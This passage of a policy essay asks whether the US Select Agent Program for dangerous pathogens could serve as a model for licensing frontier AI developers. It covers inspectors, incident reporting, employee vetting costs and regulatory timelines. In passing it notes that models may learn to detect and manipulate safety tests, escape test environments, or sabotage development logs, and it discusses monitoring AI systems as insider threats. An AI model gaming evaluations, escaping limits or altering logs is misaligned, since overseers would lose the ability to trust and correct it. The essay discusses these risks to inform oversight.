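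Runs that automate AI research pose a different problem, because a company may gradually let its models write more code, run more experiments and make more decisions without any one experiment marking the start of automation. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether progress has doubled in speed, which may become clear only after the danger exists.

A better trigger would be something the company decides to do. For example, it might need approval before letting a model change how its successor is trained without a person reviewing each change. Dario Amodei has suggested a 60- to 90-day wait before companies use a powerful model to build the next one, which is similar because a regulator can tell when that use begins. To enforce either rule, the regulator would need continuous access to the company's records, since this work happens on the company's own computers.

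### Inspectors and outside reviewers

Anthropic's 2026 policy already calls for outside reviewers to read unredacted versions of its risk reports, and the company asks them to publish their findings. Reviewers may criticize the company but must protect confidential information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, approves the choice of reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures.

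Anthropic chooses its reviewers and can change the arrangement by rewriting its policy, and the reviewers lack federal inspectors' power to arrive without warning and stop an activity immediately. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who resembles a Responsible Official but answers to the company instead of the government. A license could require similar posts and reviews at every developer, and let the regulator choose the reviewers and enter offices and data centers.

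The tests would be harder to carry over than the right of entry. Inspectors can see a broken lock, but finding a dangerous ability in a model takes careful experiments, and failing to find it doesn't prove that it's absent. Anthropic warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A company could also train a model to do well on known tests, so Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend keeping standard tests private and updating them often.

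Inspectors would also have to examine how a company shows that a model is safe. The program's inspectors missed the flaws in Dugway's tests for live anthrax. An AI inspector who checked only that a company had completed its safety tests could miss similar flaws.

The program relies on federal inspectors with scientific training, though one of the former officials thought they often struggled to keep up with the latest research. The government would have more difficulty hiring AI specialists than biologists. It has long funded and conducted biological research, and it probably pays biologists closer to what they could earn elsewhere. Outside experts could help, but somebody in the government would need to know enough to judge their advice.

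### Incident reports

The program's three kinds of report have fairly natural AI counterparts.

| Report under the program | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| Theft | An intruder or employee copies model weights |
| Loss | A company finds access to the weights that it cannot explain |
| Release (an escape or exposure) | A model leaves its test environment or acts outside the limits set for it |

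An AI law could copy the duty to report problems immediately, even if the company has since fixed them, and the duty to tell Congress the totals each year. Anthropic already has a process for staff to report violations of its policy. It promises to tell its board about confirmed violations that pose a serious safety risk, but says only that it may tell the public. A legal duty would leave the company less discretion.

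The definition of a release would need to be narrow. People constantly try to get around the safeguards on popular models, and counting every success as a release would make the serious cases hard to find. A regulator might ask for immediate reports when a model is stolen, escapes or helps someone with weapons, and monthly totals for lesser failures.

Self-reporting by AI developers would have the same weakness it had at Texas A&M, which hid a worker's infection until outsiders obtained its records. But computers can record events that nobody chooses to report. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work, and an inspector could compare a company's reports with such logs. The company would have to protect the logs from its own models, since a model capable of sabotage might alter them.

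### Vetting 5,000 employees

If Congress required everyone at a 5,000-person AI developer to pass the same FBI check as laboratory staff, that one company would need 5,000 approvals. The entire select agent program granted 4,210 in 2024.

At the 2024 rate of about one refusal for every 234 approvals, the FBI would identify about 21 restricted persons. The true number could easily be lower or higher. Seven of the 18 refusals in 2024 were for being in the country unlawfully, which should be rare at a company that sponsors visas. However, the ban on unlawful drug users could affect many technology workers if investigators applied it strictly, because cannabis is legal for adults in California but remains a controlled substance under federal law.

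The nationality grounds would exclude the wrong people for this purpose. An Iranian engineer on a work visa would fail automatically, because Iran is on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism. China is not on the list, so a Chinese engineer would pass unless the check found something else. If the main concern is that China might steal American models, the check would do almost nothing to prevent it. Congress could bar all Chinese citizens, but that would exclude many people who had done nothing wrong and might encourage them to join foreign competitors.

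The company could reduce the burden by limiting access to the weights. The next table compares checking everyone with checking only the 250 employees who could obtain a copy of the weights, assuming the same share of foreign nationals in both groups. The assumed wait is two months for citizens and six for foreign nationals, in line with what laboratories say about the current checks, and nobody can do their job while waiting.

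| | All 5,000 employees | 250 with access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the program's 2024 approvals | 119% | 6% |
| Renewals per year, at one every three years | 1,667 | 83 |
| Expected refusals | 21 | 1 |
| Cost of Tier 1-style vetting, at $2,000 each | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Work lost while waiting | 1,500 person-years | 75 person-years |

The vetting fee would be minor. Even $10 million is 1 percent of the $1 billion in yearly spending at which Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulation could begin. The delay would be a bigger problem. Provisional access of the kind the government allowed in 2003 would avoid it, but some people would be working before they had been vetted.

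The FBI's capacity would also matter, since it could process only about 1,200 applications a month in late 2003. At that rate, checking one developer's whole staff would take about four months, and checking the staff of five developers of that size would take almost 21 months. Checking only the people with access to model weights at all five would take about a month.

The smaller group leaves out people who know how to train the models, including engineers who could take the training methods to a rival without copying any files. A law could cover them too, but it would then apply to a large part of the company.

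The value of vetting staff depends on the threat. In 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, reasoning that dangerous biological misuse was more likely to involve many users getting around a model's safeguards than an employee stealing the weights. But it recommends that the industry protect models from malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive, once the models can automate AI research. The Select Agent Program could not put off protecting against insiders in this way, because one insider with anthrax can kill people directly.

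Anthropic also plans to monitor its AI systems as possible insider threats, since they may have access to code and training data. An FBI records check cannot screen an AI system, so a developer would need technical limits on what its models could reach. The select agent rules never had to include such limits because the pathogens they cover do not carry out laboratory work.

### A law passed after an incident

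Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggested that strict rules on AI research might come only after a "warning shot", since Congress created the select agent rules after attacks. The timeline of the select agent rules from 2001 to 2005 gives some idea of how long AI rules might then take.

AI progress can be measured by the length of task a system can usually complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and so grows eightfold in a year. Anthropic illustrates its policy with a similar figure, ninefold yearly growth in "effective" computing, which combines three times as much hardware with three times better efficiency. The last column assumes a much slower pace, doubling once a year.

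| Months after the first anthrax letters | What happened | AI counterpart | Growth in task length, four-month doubling | Growth, yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | USA PATRIOT Act creates new crimes | Congress bans the most dangerous conduct | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 9 | 2002 Act requires registration | Congress requires licenses | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 15 | Agencies publish interim rules | Regulator publishes its first thresholds | 13 times | 2.4 times |
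| 26 | Existing laboratories must hold certificates | Developers must hold licenses | 90 times | 4.4 times |
| 42 | Agencies publish final rules | Final rules | 1,400 times | 11 times |

If models could do one day's work at the time of the incident, they could do about four months' work by the time licenses became compulsory, or almost a week's work at the slower pace. The figure for the final rules is not a sensible forecast, because growth may slow long before then. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous. Even at the slower pace, regulators would be writing rules for models much more capable than those that existed when Congress acted.

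Anthropic's assessments of its models show a similar change. In September 2023 it judged that Claude 2 and similar models did not appear to pose significant risks of catastrophe. By February 2026 it found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate entry-level AI research, though it concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold. That was a gap of 29 months, about the same as between the anthrax letters and February 2004, when many laboratories had only recently received their certificates.

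An AI law could start faster in some ways, because there are only a few frontier developers and Congress could write the first duties into the statute instead of waiting for a regulator. The 2002 Act gave laboratories 90 days to notify HHS of their agents. An AI law could require companies to notify the government and follow their own published safety plans within a similar time. Requiring companies to follow their own plans would make weak plans binding as well as strong ones, so it would work only as a temporary measure.

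An AI regulator would need a way to revise its rules quickly. The latest select agent review took almost five years from the request for comments to the new list, while Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Congress could let the regulator change thresholds immediately and take comments afterward, with a deadline for confirming or dropping each change. Companies would face more uncertainty, but they would get relief sooner if a threshold proved too strict.

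### A few companies and one large customer

Licensing AI developers would be easier in some ways because there are few major ones. The Select Agent Program has to divide its inspectors among 230 entities, but an AI regulator could keep staff permanently at each major developer. It would probably also notice a new one, since training the largest models takes huge data centers that are difficult to hide. It could still miss smaller companies and stolen copies of models.

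Having few companies also makes each one harder to punish. The 2019 Fort Detrick shutdown halted work at only one of the program's many laboratories. Suspending one of five AI developers would affect a much larger share of the industry, along with every business that relied on that developer's models. The power to halt one training run or one use of a model, similar to the program's immediate actions, would be more credible than the power to close the company.

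Competition is also stronger in AI. Universities and state laboratories make up most of the program's registered entities, and they rarely lose business because a certificate is late. An AI company that waited a year for a license could fall several models behind its competitors. The risk of such delays would put heavy pressure on the regulator to approve licenses quickly and on companies to understate risks.

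The same competition is an argument for a compulsory rule. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, explaining that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers. A license required of every American developer would remove the disadvantage careful companies face against domestic rivals, though foreign companies could still move ahead. The argument can be right even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in binding its rivals to rules it already follows.

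The government's lack of AI expertise would have the small benefit that an AI regulator, unlike CDC, would not be inspecting its own agency's work. But the regulator would have to find expertise elsewhere, perhaps at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which Smith suggests as one possible home for licensing. He argues that speed may matter most of all, and a regulator without experts would have to choose between working slowly and trusting the companies.

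The government's role as a customer could bring back the conflict of interest. An agency that relied on a developer's models might not want another agency to suspend the developer's license, and officials could threaten to withhold a license to get better contract terms. The National Security Agency, which leads the group designing the government's early access to new models, has its own uses for models that are good at hacking. Congress could reduce this conflict by assigning licensing to an agency that does not buy frontier models for its own operations, and by requiring that agency to publish its reasons for each decision except where they would reveal secrets.
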